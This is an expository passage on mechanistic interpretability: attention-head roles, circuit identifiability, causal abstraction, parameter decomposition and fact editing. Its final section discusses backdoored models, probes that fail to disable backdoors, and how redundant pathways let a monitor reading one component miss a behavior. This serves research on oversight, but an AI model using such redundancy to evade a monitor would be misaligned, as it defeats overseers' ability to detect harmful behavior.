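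The overlap that Merullo and colleagues found, 25 heads out of 32, is 0.78 on the same scale. That is higher than 0.56, but much less striking than it would be if unrelated tasks shared nothing. The comparison is rough because the models differ and Merullo and colleagues counted only heads.

MLP blocks account for much of the low specificity. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six EAP-IG circuits, of which 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. Each MLP block contains thousands of neurons, and zeroing all of them could disrupt almost any task, so the low specificity is weak evidence about whether a single head has a narrow role. One of the three heads attended mostly to the marker at the start of the text, and the other two attended to relevant tokens whatever the task. Mean ablation gave similar gaps of 1.6 and 6.9 points, so the use of zero ablation doesn't explain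 the result.

Components that belonged to one circuit and not another were not reliably specific to that circuit's task either. For most tasks, removing them hurt performance on other tasks as much as on the task itself. The exception was addition, whose exclusive components accounted for 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

### Specific among twelve tasks

Some late heads in GPT-2 small do look specialized. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, studied twelve tasks by calculating how changes to each weight would affect the loss on several paraphrases of a prompt, rather than by comparing original and altered prompts. They looked for patterns the paraphrases shared, then sorted heads by how many tasks each head mattered for and whether its patterns matched across tasks.

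Nine heads in the first three layers served all twelve tasks. One of them was head 0.1, so the label "duplicate-token head" seems to describe one use of a much more general component. Specialized heads appeared only from layer 7 on. One group, which included name movers 9.6 and 9.9, backup head 10.2 and three S-inhibition heads, mattered mainly for indirect objects. When Zhang and colleagues limited the residual stream to the directions associated with this group, the logit difference rose by 0.67 for indirect objects and fell for the other eleven tasks, though most of the falls were too small to distinguish from chance.

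Another pair, 9.1 and 10.7, seemed to specialize in comparing numbers, as when a model supplies a later year to complete a sentence about a war that began in 1732. According to the paper's text, this pair had no clear effect on the other ten tasks. But the results table shows a fall of 0.50 on the indirect object task, marked as highly significant. That fall is larger than the gains of 0.32 and 0.40 on the two number tasks.

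That fall is unsurprising for head 10.7, the negative name mover. Its copy-suppression rule might also help with numbers by making the model less likely to repeat the starting year, though Zhang and colleagues didn't test this. Either way, "number-comparison head" and "negative name mover" would both be poor labels for it.

The heads that seem specific to indirect objects may also have roles in tasks the study didn't test. Head 10.2, for example, may look specific only because the twelve tasks don't include the other jobs Kissane and colleagues found for it, copying digits and completing web addresses.

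### Different circuits for different inputs

A component's role might also change when the inputs change but the task doesn't. According to *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), Nainani and colleagues found that on variants of the indirect-object prompt, the model reuses the original circuit but adds some connections from the input. The paper warns against assuming either that a circuit will be reused in a new setting or that it won't.

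*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* examines a simpler change, varying how common the words are. In its main copying task, the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, some unrelated words and then A B C again, and should predict D. The researchers sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the training data and added a mixed control condition. For each of these five conditions, they extracted three circuits from each of five Pythia models, using new words each time, for a total of 75 circuits.

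These circuits consist of connections between components, and the search removes a connection if doing so barely changes the model's predictions. Circuits for rare and common words differed. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, two circuits from different frequency bands overlapped by 0.37 on average. A plausible interpretation is that some connections specialize in rare words.

Two circuits from the same band overlapped by only 0.39. The researchers also started with the connections found in all five conditions and added those found in only one. Specialized connections would have helped mainly with the words used to find them. In the largest model, the added connections raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own band and by 0.733 on the others, or 97% as much. In the other models, this ratio ranged from 81% to 96%.

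The five conditions shared most of the useful structure. In each of the four models above 70 million parameters, the connections found in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. The researchers also swapped the model's internal state at the final position between prompts with rare and common words. In the same four models, the output followed the swapped-in state at least 94% of the time.

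The paper considers three reasons why the circuits differ:

- **Unstable extraction.** The search gives different results when repeated with new words from the same band. In the largest model, only 21–27% of the connections appeared in all three runs for a band, yet a circuit from one run worked about equally well on the words from another.
- **Several equally small circuits.** Suppose that copying needs connection P and either Q or R. A search that tests Q first will remove it and then have to keep R, while a search that starts with R will keep Q. A slight change in the inputs could decide which one survives. The near-equal performance of different circuits supports this explanation.
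- **Real alternative pathways.** The model might contain separate routes from the input to the answer, each able to do the task with the others disabled. The results are compatible with this but don't establish it. To test it, researchers would have to disable whole circuits selectively and see whether others still worked.

One result is some evidence against completely separate routes. When the researchers disrupted only a circuit's connections, accuracy fell to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits and to less than half a percent for the others. A second complete route outside the circuit should have preserved some of the behavior. The test isn't decisive, because the disrupted connections carried signals from an altered prompt, and those signals could have interfered with another route.

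To check that their method could detect real specialization, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two rules. On one cue, the model had to copy from the prompt, and on the other, it had to ignore the prompt and use a memorized table. Ablations confirmed that six of the models needed attention heads for copying and MLP blocks for the table. In these models, connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method would therefore have detected a similar negative result for word frequency, at least if the specialization was as sharp as in these small models.

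The researchers repeated the main analyses on subject-verb agreement and again found circuits that differed but largely worked for one another's words. They varied only word frequency, and their method treats a connection as the same at every position in the text, so it could miss specialization by position.

A component can also stay in the circuit while the signals it carries change. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites work by Franco and colleagues in which the same name-mover head received different internal signals for different sentence templates but kept its overall role. Comparing lists of components can therefore overstate or understate how similar two circuits are.

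### Moving a head's state to another prompt

If a head carries an instruction such as "add", moving its activation to a prompt that calls for subtraction should push the model toward adding. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) tested this in three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using short questions about arithmetic, number comparisons, digit properties, dates and times.

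Before trying the transfer, Quirke ran three weaker tests. On time questions in Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the selected heads pass all three. A question might ask what time it is three hours before or after a given time.

| Test | What the researcher does | Result for time questions in Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Remove five selected heads and measure the log-probability of the right answer | Falls by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 on any other kind of question |
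| Readability | Train a simple classifier to identify the kind of question from selected heads' outputs | 77–91% accurate across Qwen's kinds of question |
| Repair in the same prompt | Remove the leading head, 0.0, then restore its normal output | Restoring it over the question repairs 82% of the damage; over the answer, 6% |
| Transfer to another prompt | Move head 0.0's output from an addition question to a subtraction question | Raises the addition question's answer by 1.209, but a control raises the source answer by 1.338 |

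Taken alone, the first three results might suggest that head 0.0 signals whether to add or subtract. The transfer seems to support this reading, since it raises the log-probability of the addition question's answer by 1.209, making that answer about 3.4 times as likely.

The control used a source question that called for the same operation as the target, so the patch couldn't replace one operation with another. It still made the source question's answer about 3.8 times as likely. Quirke also found that the original patch raised the scores of other answers, including impossible ones. The original patch therefore transferred broad information about the source question, not an instruction to add.

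This is less surprising because head 0.0 is in the first layer, where it can read only the encoded tokens of the prompt. Moving its output at every position mostly moves information about which words the question contains. Removing that information would harm the answer, and restoring it would repair the harm, whether or not the head does anything specific to time.

Other heads failed in different ways. In Mistral-7B, restoring head 25.12 on a question about dates repaired all the damage from removing it, but moving its output to another question changed the log-probability of the original question's answer by only 0.001. In Llama-3-8B, head 8.11 passed the repair test for comparisons, but moving its output to another question made the original question's answer less likely.

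Head 23.12 was the main head for arithmetic in Qwen, and nearly all of its effect came while the model was producing the answer. Even "arithmetic head" would be too specific a label, because removing the group of five heads that it dominates changed up to 10% of answers on other kinds of question, compared with about 9% of exact arithmetic answers.

### What the failed transfers leave open

None of the heads Quirke tested passed all four tests, but the full transfer test with matched controls covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and kind of question. Each kind of question had 25 examples built on fixed templates. The transfers involved only single heads or small groups of heads, so an instruction to add could be stored in the MLP layers or spread over more heads.

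Similar transfers succeed elsewhere. A function vector represents a task and is computed by averaging activations over prompts that contain worked examples of that task. When Quirke added one to Qwen on prompts that didn't specify the task, the success rate rose from 27% to 80%. The same vector had no effect when the prompt asked for the opposite task. Overriding an instruction is evidently harder than supplying a missing one, and the tests on heads all required overriding one.

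A second control used a tiny transformer trained to add and subtract. In one of three training runs, the model stored the operation compactly enough to move, and an intervention switched its answers 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the strongest random control. The other two runs didn't store it compactly enough to test the method. In the successful run, the intervention changed the residual stream directly rather than a head's output, so neither control shows that the method would detect an instruction carried by a head.

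Transfer also succeeded in the indirect-object circuit, where Wang and colleagues patched in the S-inhibition heads' outputs from altered sentences. But those heads carry the position and identity of a repeated name, which is more modest than an operation such as addition, and the sentences were closely matched. A head may therefore carry information that transfers even if it doesn't perform the whole task, and its label should name only that information.

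### Heads that trade places during training

A head's role may change during training. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed Pythia models through 300 billion tokens of training. They extracted circuits from 154 saved copies of each model with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and scored the heads on how strongly they showed known behaviors such as induction or name moving.

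Induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion training tokens. Name movers appeared between 2 and 8 billion, as the models learned the indirect-object task or just before. Larger models didn't develop these behaviors much sooner than smaller ones.

After that, performance stayed fairly steady while the behavior of individual heads changed. A head that strongly showed a behavior at one stage could show it weakly or not at all later, and other heads could begin to show it. But Tigges and colleagues found that the steps of the indirect-object computation stayed the same, so the claim that the model has name movers held for longer than the claim that a particular head is one.

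Some of the apparent changes in the circuits' components could come from inconsistent searches, since *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found large differences between repeated searches of a single finished model. But the 2024 study also tracked individual heads in the 160-million-parameter model, using scores that don't depend on which components a search keeps.

The study also found that copy-suppression heads help identify the indirect object in Pythia, whereas head 10.7 hurts performance on this task in GPT-2 small. In Pythia, earlier components already favor both names before these heads act, and the heads lower the prediction of the name that appears more often, which is the wrong answer. The negative mover in GPT-2 Medium does something similar and had the largest direct effect of any head in that circuit. The same general rule, suppressing a predicted repetition, can therefore fit heads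 in several models even though some help on the task and others hurt.

A head can also change from one known type to another during training. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with the heads that produce function vectors. They found that the two types are distinct but correlated, and that many function-vector heads began as induction heads. Training may therefore have selected such a head for two roles in turn, first copying and then representing a task.

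## Small networks with known computations, and the choice of parts

Nobody knows the correct account of how GPT-2 works, so a researcher who assigns a role to one of its heads cannot check that role against a known answer. Such checks are possible in small networks. Researchers can train one on a task whose best solution they have derived mathematically, or make it so small that a program can list every possible explanation and count how many fit. Both approaches suggest that a network's behavior often does not determine how the computation is divided among its components.

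### Why the division of work can be arbitrary

Suppose that two heads attend entirely to the same earlier token, and that together they must raise the right answer's logit by 4. Their outputs add up in the residual stream, so only the total matters to the rest of the network. The heads could split it in many ways:

| What the two heads add | Loss without the first | Loss without the second | Loss without both |
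|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 and 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 and −1 | 5 | −1 | 4 |

The three networks make the same predictions, but ablating one head at a time would give three different descriptions of them. In the last network, removing the second head raises the logit by 1, so a researcher might conclude that its role is to suppress the right answer. Shapley values don't help here, because the heads' effects are additive and each head's value is just its own contribution to the logit.

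The argument also applies to the heads' full outputs. If two heads have the same attention shares $A_{ij}$, their combined output is

$$h_i^{(1)} + h_i^{(2)} = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\left(W_{OV}^{(1)} + W_{OV}^{(2)}\right)x_j$$

If two heads attend in exactly the same way, adding a matrix $M$ to one head's $W_{OV}$ and subtracting it from the other's leaves the sum of their outputs unchanged. Many choices of $M$ are possible, but not all, because each head can read and write only a limited number of directions (64 of the 768 in GPT-2 small). Heads in real models seldom attend in exactly the same way, so there are usually fewer ways to change their matrices without changing the sum.

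The training text can't determine the split either, because the prediction error depends only on the sum. The split depends on the random starting weights and the details of the training method. For example, many training methods include weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. If each head's share were a single weight, the penalties would be 2² + 2² = 8, 3² + 1² = 10 and 5² + (−1)² = 26, so weight decay would favor the even split.

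The ablation results are still correct. In the network that splits the work into 3 and 1, the first head does contribute 3. But the task doesn't require that number, and training again from other starting weights could produce a different one.

### Independent computations in shared heads

*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, a 2026 ICML paper, looks for this freedom in trained transformers. Several independent hidden processes, called factors, generate the training sequences. To predict the next token well, a network has to estimate the state of each factor and update each estimate separately. Because the researchers designed the factors, they could work out what these updates should be.

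They could also expect the network to keep the estimates separate. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) predicts that a transformer will store each factor in its own part of the activation space, at right angles to the others. One of its tests counts the dimensions that the factors take up. If one factor takes up two and another takes up three, together they should take up five, and a smaller total would mean that they overlap.

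Although the factors were stored separately, the study found that each one didn't necessarily have its own head. Some heads specialized in one factor, some combined with others to update a single factor, and some contributed to several factors at once. The pattern depended on the number of heads, the course of training and the mathematical properties of the process that generated the sequences.

The theory constrains only the heads' total contribution to each factor. To recover that total, the study combines where each head attends with what it writes for that factor. Suppose that a factor's update requires 0.5 of a signal from the previous token. One head might give that token 0.8 of its attention and write the signal at strength 1, contributing 0.8. Another might give it 0.6 of its attention and write at strength −0.5, contributing −0.3. The contributions add up to the required 0.5, though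 one could not infer that number from either head's attention pattern.

A head can therefore look uninterpretable while taking part in a precise computation. Luger and colleagues suspected that groups of heads in language models compute things in this way, but had no confirmed example. The ICML study confirms that trained transformers can do this in a setting where the right answer is known, but it doesn't show how often language models do it. According to the paper, an unreadable head in a language model might also be polysemantic, or the researcher might have divided the network wrongly.

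*An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* describes a one-layer network with two heads that solves its task perfectly. The heads share the task even though they attend to different tokens. They rely on attention working like a series of if-else choices. If a head attends to token B only when token A is absent, its attention to B also carries information about A. What the head copies from B can then depend on a token it isn't attending to, and this effect makes sense only in combination with the other head's output.

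### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

A researcher who finds one convincing explanation rarely knows how many others would have passed the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted all the explanations that passed, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. They wanted to know whether the explanations were identifiable, meaning that only one fits the evidence the method allows.

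One of their networks had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They searched it in the two ways that researchers search larger models. Starting from the parts, they tried every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that computed XOR without error. On average, each circuit's neurons could be read as logic gates in about 536 ways. Starting from the algorithm, they took two algorithms that build XOR from simpler gates and looked for groups of neurons that behaved like those gates. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

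A made-up network shows how one set of activations can be interpreted in two ways. It has two neurons, P and Q, and it outputs 1 if their activations add up to more than 0.5.

| Inputs | P | Q | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | −0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a neuron counts as "on" above 0.5, P detects that only the first input is 1, Q detects that only the second is, and the answer is 1 if either neuron is on. But a researcher could put the cutoff at −0.05. Then P is on unless only the second input is 1, Q is on unless only the first is, and the answer is 1 unless both neurons are on. Both readings give the right answer for all four input combinations, but they give P nearly opposite jobs.

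Swapping activations between inputs can distinguish the two readings. Suppose we run the network on inputs 1, 1 and overwrite P with −0.1, its value for inputs 0, 1. If the cutoff is −0.05, P is now off, so the answer should become 1. If the cutoff is 0.5, P was already off, so the answer should stay 0. The sum is −0.1, so the answer is 0, which fits only the reading with the higher cutoff.

Swaps of this kind can leave more than one explanation. The 159 matches in the XOR network all passed every swap. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. These medians exclude networks in which the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match for an algorithm, and none had exactly one reading of a circuit.

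The counts probably overstate the disagreement, since two circuits that differ by a single connection count as two explanations. A network that has to learn only XOR also has a lot of spare capacity. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, though beyond four gates the change was no longer statistically significant. Language models have to perform far more tasks, which might reduce the number of explanations, but they are also far larger, which might increase it.

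Nobody can list every explanation of a language model, but Méloux and colleagues trained a somewhat larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also found circuits with different connections in real models, but in the largest model it studied, all 25 heads with the usual induction pattern belonged to the circuits' shared core.

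### Causal abstraction

The swapping test comes from causal abstraction, which defines what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives "this head implements copying" as an example of a description that causal abstraction can be used to check. Someone first proposes a mapping from states of the network to states of the algorithm. The description is correct if corresponding changes to the network and the algorithm always have corresponding effects.

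Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. An obvious algorithm checks whether the first pair matches, checks whether the second pair matches, and compares the two results.

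In a small hand-built network, two neurons compare the first pair of objects, coded as numbers $x_1$ and $x_2$, by computing $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$. Both neurons are at 0 if the objects match, and one is positive if they don't. The two neurons together perform the step "does the first pair match?", which makes this a simple case of distributed computation. Neither can do it alone, because each detects a difference in only one direction.

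To test the mapping, researchers can run the network on an input whose first pair matches and whose second pair doesn't, so the answer is no. They then replace the activations of the two neurons that handle the second pair with those from another input, whose second pair does match. Under the algorithm, the answer should change to yes. The mapping's fit is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree.

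In earlier work on a network that had learned the task, Geiger and others couldn't find groups of neurons that matched the steps of the algorithm. They found a match after rotating the axes of a hidden layer's activation space, which replaces single neurons with directions that combine several neurons. Geiger and colleagues conclude that whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which mappings of this kind a researcher allows. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), which proposes a statistical test for such explanations, accordingly treats the mapping as part of the claim.

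### When the mapping does the work

The test becomes meaningless if researchers allow any mapping. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that an unrestricted mapping can match almost any network to any algorithm that gives the same answers. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations in each layer, and that a layer's activations can lead to every possible output.

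The reason is that such a mapping can work like a lookup table. It can identify the input from the activations, compute the algorithm's intermediate value for that input, and label the activations with that value. When a swap requires a different value, the mapping supplies activations that lead to the output the algorithm would produce, even if the network itself computed none of the intermediate steps.

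The experiments confirm this. With a flexible mapping, untrained language models matched an algorithm for the indirect-object task on 100% of swaps. The smallest Pythia models, which can't do the task, also matched. But as training progressed, simpler mappings were enough for a perfect match, which suggests that the complexity of the mapping could serve as evidence.

Most researchers avoid the problem by allowing only linear mappings, such as rotations. This is safe only if networks store information linearly, and some small recurrent networks don't. They store a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and its place in a sequence in the vector's length. Geiger and colleagues knew of no comparable case in a pretrained language model in 2025, so the restriction is reasonable, but it is still an assumption, as Sutter and colleagues point out. The restriction also doesn't guarantee a single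 answer. Méloux and colleagues found 159 matches even when they assigned each gate to a group of ordinary neurons, without a rotation.

### What to do with several good explanations

An obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi have developed criteria for doing so. Geiger and colleagues give a reason to value simplicity even when it makes an explanation somewhat less accurate. Suppose a network compares pairs correctly except on one input. An algorithm with that exception built in would match the network perfectly, but by that standard the network would never make a mistake. We need the simpler algorithm to call the odd answer an error, much as we need a standard of health to call a heart diseased.

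Simplicity doesn't always determine which part to choose, though. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a case of overdetermination, in which a network copies its input to two places, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. Either copy on its own is enough to produce the right output. The two are equally simple, and swapping them leaves the network unchanged, so simplicity gives no reason to prefer one, and neither does any other criterion that treats them alike.

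Asking more questions of the network does settle it. The table shows what happens when the input is 0 and an experimenter forces A or B to 1:

| | Ordinary run, input 1 | Input 0, A forced to 1 | Input 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A alone | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B alone | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both parts agrees with the network throughout, even though neither part is necessary. Adding questions can only remove candidates from the list of perfect explanations. In this example the researcher already knows which questions to ask, but finding them in a large network is still an open problem.

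Another response is to accept several explanations. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which make identical predictions from different starting points. Méloux and colleagues suggest that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation helps someone predict or control the network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) groups all mappings that lead to the same interpretation, so differences in where the algorithm is located no longer count as disagreements. This doesn't reconcile explanations that involve different algorithms. Explanations that agree on every input tested so far may also disagree on the next one, so accepting several is safe only for questions on which they agree.

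*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating explanations as statistical estimates. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" regions because the standard analysis hadn't corrected for the number of regions tested. The corresponding check in interpretability is to run the same method on networks with random weights and calculate

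$$p = \frac{1 + \text{random networks that fit at least as well}}{1 + \text{random networks tried}}$$

A small $p$ means that the explanation fits the trained network unusually well. A mapping flexible enough to fit every random network perfectly would have a $p$ of 1, so its fit to the trained network would not be evidence for the explanation.

When this check was applied to BERT, simple classifiers trained on the activations of each layer could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than guessing. But classifiers trained on 100 randomly initialized copies of BERT did about as well, and no layer of the real model was statistically distinguishable from the copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. The other layers may still contain the information, but much of it comes from the encoded words, so finding it there doesn't show that training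 gave those layers a role.

Comparison with random networks rules out explanations that would fit any network, but it can't decide between two explanations that both fit the trained network better than any random one. In that case, the paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit. *Position* (2026) similarly asks researchers to state the assumptions behind their causal claims. One assumption it lists for activation patching is that patching doesn't activate dormant parallel circuits. The work on backup heads gives reason to doubt this.

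### Splitting the weights into simpler pieces

Perhaps researchers find multiple explanations because they divide networks in the wrong places. Heads and neurons are units of the architecture, though neurons may be better parts than most researchers had assumed. Nothing in training requires a computation to stay inside one head. *Beyond Components* splits heads and MLPs into finer directions and finds separate computations within a single head. Its method requires these directions to be at right angles, but features stored in superposition might not be.

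Parameter decomposition has no such requirement. As developed at Goodfire by Bushnaq and colleagues, it writes each weight matrix as a sum of very simple pieces:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{T} + \Delta$$

Each piece reads one direction and writes one direction: given an activation vector $x$, it computes the number $v_c \cdot x$ and outputs that multiple of $u_c$. The matrix $\Delta$ is the remainder, which the method is designed to keep small. A matrix can have more pieces than it has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

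Any matrix can be split like this in endless ways, so the method trains the pieces to meet four conditions:

- Together with the remainder, they add up to the original weights.
- As few of them as possible are necessary at any one token.
- The others can be removed, wholly or partly and in any combination, without changing the output.
- Each one is as simple as possible.

The words "in any combination" matter because the effects of two pieces can cancel. Suppose one piece adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that only removed them together would count them as unnecessary. Removing either one alone shifts the logit by 3, so the stricter condition counts both as necessary. During training, the method searches for the combinations whose removal changes the output most and adjusts the pieces to reduce that change.

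This could avoid the problem of the arbitrary division of work between heads. A piece can extend across all the heads in a layer, so if two heads share a job, a single piece can include both shares. The number of mechanisms would then be the same whether the heads split the job as 3 and 1 or as 2 and 2.

### What Goodfire found

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to all 24 weight matrices in the four layers of their small language model. They allowed for 38,912 pieces, of which the model used about 10,000 overall and only 205 on average at any one token. In a separate check, they varied the allowance from half to four times its original size, and the number of pieces in use hardly changed. Transcoders, which are learned dictionaries that imitate MLP layers, used more features when allowed more. The number of pieces therefore seems to depend less on the researcher's settings than the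 number of transcoder features does.

In the second layer, every piece that shapes where the heads attend spanned more than one head. Besides the pair of pieces that directs attention to recent tokens, the team studied a pair that directs it to earlier punctuation and line breaks. One head attends to these far back in the text, while others attend to them only a few tokens back. Both pairs use the same query piece, which is necessary at almost every token. This query piece helps direct attention to different tokens depending on which key piece it is paired with, so even these finer parts can have more than one role.

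Another query piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It is strongly active on most of them but usually necessary only after "it", "there" or "here", because it affects attention only if a matching key piece was active earlier. Listing the words that activate it would therefore overstate its contribution. The two pieces together sometimes link a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. The query piece is mostly in one head, with a smaller share in another, so some computations do roughly follow the division into heads.

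The pieces don't fully reproduce the model. The table shows the prediction error with different pieces left in, and how far through its training the original model had the same error:

| What remains | Prediction error | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Necessary pieces, with the others partly removed at random | 2.84 | 27% |
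| Necessary pieces only | 2.94 | 12% |

The model also withstood only a limited search for damaging combinations. After 20 search steps, its predictions had changed moderately (a KL divergence of 0.83). After 160 steps, the divergence was 25, and Bushnaq and colleagues describe the decomposition at that point as not at all robust. They add that complete robustness might not be desirable, but the third condition holds only in part.

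The pieces are not entirely identifiable either. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) reports that across two decompositions of the same model from different random starts, the best-matching directions had an average similarity of only about 0.5, where 1 is a perfect match. Some of this mismatch is harmless, because a mechanism may need several pieces and any set that adds up to the right matrix will do, just as 4 can be 3 plus 1 or 2 plus 2. In that case, the individual pieces mean nothing by themselves.

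### Redundant mechanisms that the method can miss

Vigouroux and Sharkey decompose only the weights that process chosen inputs and leave everything else in the remainder. In a 12-layer model, they chose "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which Python programmers almost always complete with "np" and "pd". They selected two pairs of pieces that seemed specific to these completions and exchanged what the pieces wrote. The edited model completed "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np", and its predictions on most other text hardly changed. This is strong evidence about what those pieces do, because the method hadn't trained them for such an exchange.

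Redundancy is a harder problem. The method keeps as few pieces as it can, which favors keeping only one of two mechanisms when either would suffice. The condition about removing pieces in any combination doesn't prevent this, because the method never removes a mechanism it has marked as necessary, and removing the other one then makes no difference.

Vigouroux and Sharkey checked whether this happens by building a toy network with known redundancy. It had two attention layers and had to copy a number from 1 to 15. During training, they often switched off one layer or the other at random, which forced each layer to learn to copy, and after training either layer was enough. The decomposition still put many of the attention pieces involved in copying into the remainder.

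They found these pieces much as co-ablation finds backup heads. They ablated each piece twice, once in the full network and once in the extracted circuit. A piece with a hidden duplicate in the remainder should matter much more in the circuit than in the full network. By this test, the decomposition for "np" and "pd" seemed complete. But a larger decomposition, covering everything the four-layer model does with CSS (the code that sets the appearance of web pages), showed preliminary signs that it had missed redundant mechanisms. The test works only when the duplicate makes up for almost all of the loss, and it applied to only a small fraction of the pieces, so it can't show how many mechanisms are missing.

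## Safety claims that name a responsible component

Missing a duplicate matters most when people rely on a component for safety. A developer might watch one feature for signs of deception, or change a few dozen neurons in the hope of deleting dangerous knowledge. Each plan depends on a claim about the component, and four kinds of claim are common:

| Claim | What it asserts | Sense of "role" it needs | Evidence that would support it |
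|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | When the part is active, the behavior is present or about to occur | Typical behavior | Rates of hits and false alarms on broad text, including text unlike that used to find the part |
| Control | Changing the part changes the behavior | Contribution in the intact network | Turning the part up and down, compared with random changes of the same size |
| Removal | Without the part, the network lacks the capability | Contribution, including what other parts do once this one is gone | Removing parts together, asking in new formats, and trying to bring the capability back |
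| Absence | While the part is silent, the behavior is absent | Typical behavior on every input where the behavior could occur | A search for cases where the behavior occurs and the part stays silent |

None of the four strictly requires the selected role. Still, evidence that training shaped a component for some behavior would be a reason to expect the link between them to hold on new inputs.

Evidence that a component signals a behavior is easily mistaken for evidence that it controls the behavior. In 2024 Anthropic reported that probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations, could predict very accurately when a model with a backdoor (a hidden behavior set off by a trigger in the prompt) was about to misbehave. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a probe direction from the six questions in Anthropic's post and tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models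 by pushing their activations along it. This worked no better than pushing them in random directions. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but a user who only suspects a backdoor doesn't know the trigger. Sharkey and colleagues warn that probes in general detect correlations, not causes.

A component can also control a behavior without providing a useful signal for monitoring it. The 12 neurons that Yavuz zeroed in the capital-city experiment clearly affected the answers, but their activations were nearly constant, so monitoring them would have provided almost no information.

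### Why redundancy threatens removal and absence claims

Suppose that a model can produce some bad behavior through part A or through part B, and that a monitor reads only A:

| Part in use | Behavior | Monitor's reading |
|---|---|---|
| A | Occurs | Active |
| B | Occurs | Silent |
| Neither | Doesn't occur | Silent |

The signal claim about A is correct because the behavior occurs whenever A is active. The control claim is also correct, since switching A on in the last row would produce the behavior. A researcher can establish both claims by studying A alone, without learning that B exists.

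The removal claim is false because the model can still use B. The absence claim is also false, because the monitor gives the same reading in the second and third rows. Both are claims about the whole network, because they require that no other part, or set of parts, could do the job. Self-repair and dormant backups make this harder to check, since B may show little activity until A is removed. But an absence claim can fail even when nothing is removed, if the model happens to use B on an ordinary input.

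### Locating a fact and editing it

The best-known warning about safety-relevant localization comes from research on where models store facts. Researchers look for a fact's location with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They give the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and add noise to the encoding of "Space Needle" until the model no longer predicts "Seattle". They then restore the original activations at one layer. If the prediction returns, that layer carries the information the noise destroyed. The editing methods ROME and MEMIT change MLP weights in early-to-middle layers to make the model give a new answer, and causal tracing had seemed to justify choosing those layers.

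*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) tested whether edits worked best at the layers where tracing located each fact. Edit success was essentially unrelated to the tracing results. ROME and MEMIT worked well at layers 4 to 9 even for facts that tracing located in other layers. The result held for other ways of locating facts, other editing methods and other models. The paper also introduced editing tasks that resembled tracing more closely. In one of them, the tracing results helped predict edit success, but the choice of layer predicted it far better.

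Tracing measures what one layer's normal output restores in a run corrupted by noise, while editing measures what new weights do in a normal run. The new weights could change the answer by writing a strong signal that later layers pass on, wherever the old answer came from. A successful edit therefore supports the claim that changing the edited layer can control the answer, but it doesn't show that the layer stored the fact, let alone that the old fact is gone.

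Later work supports localization in one respect. In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), Guo, Syed and colleagues compared editing parts chosen because they preserve the model's output with editing parts that look up a fact when the model reads its subject. Edits confined to the lookup parts held up better when the question changed format and were harder to reverse by further training. But in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (2025), Lee and colleagues found that no particular set of weights had to change for unlearning to work, which weakens the usual reason for localizing it. Both findings can hold if unlearning can work through many different sets of weights, but changing some sets produces more robust edits than changing others.

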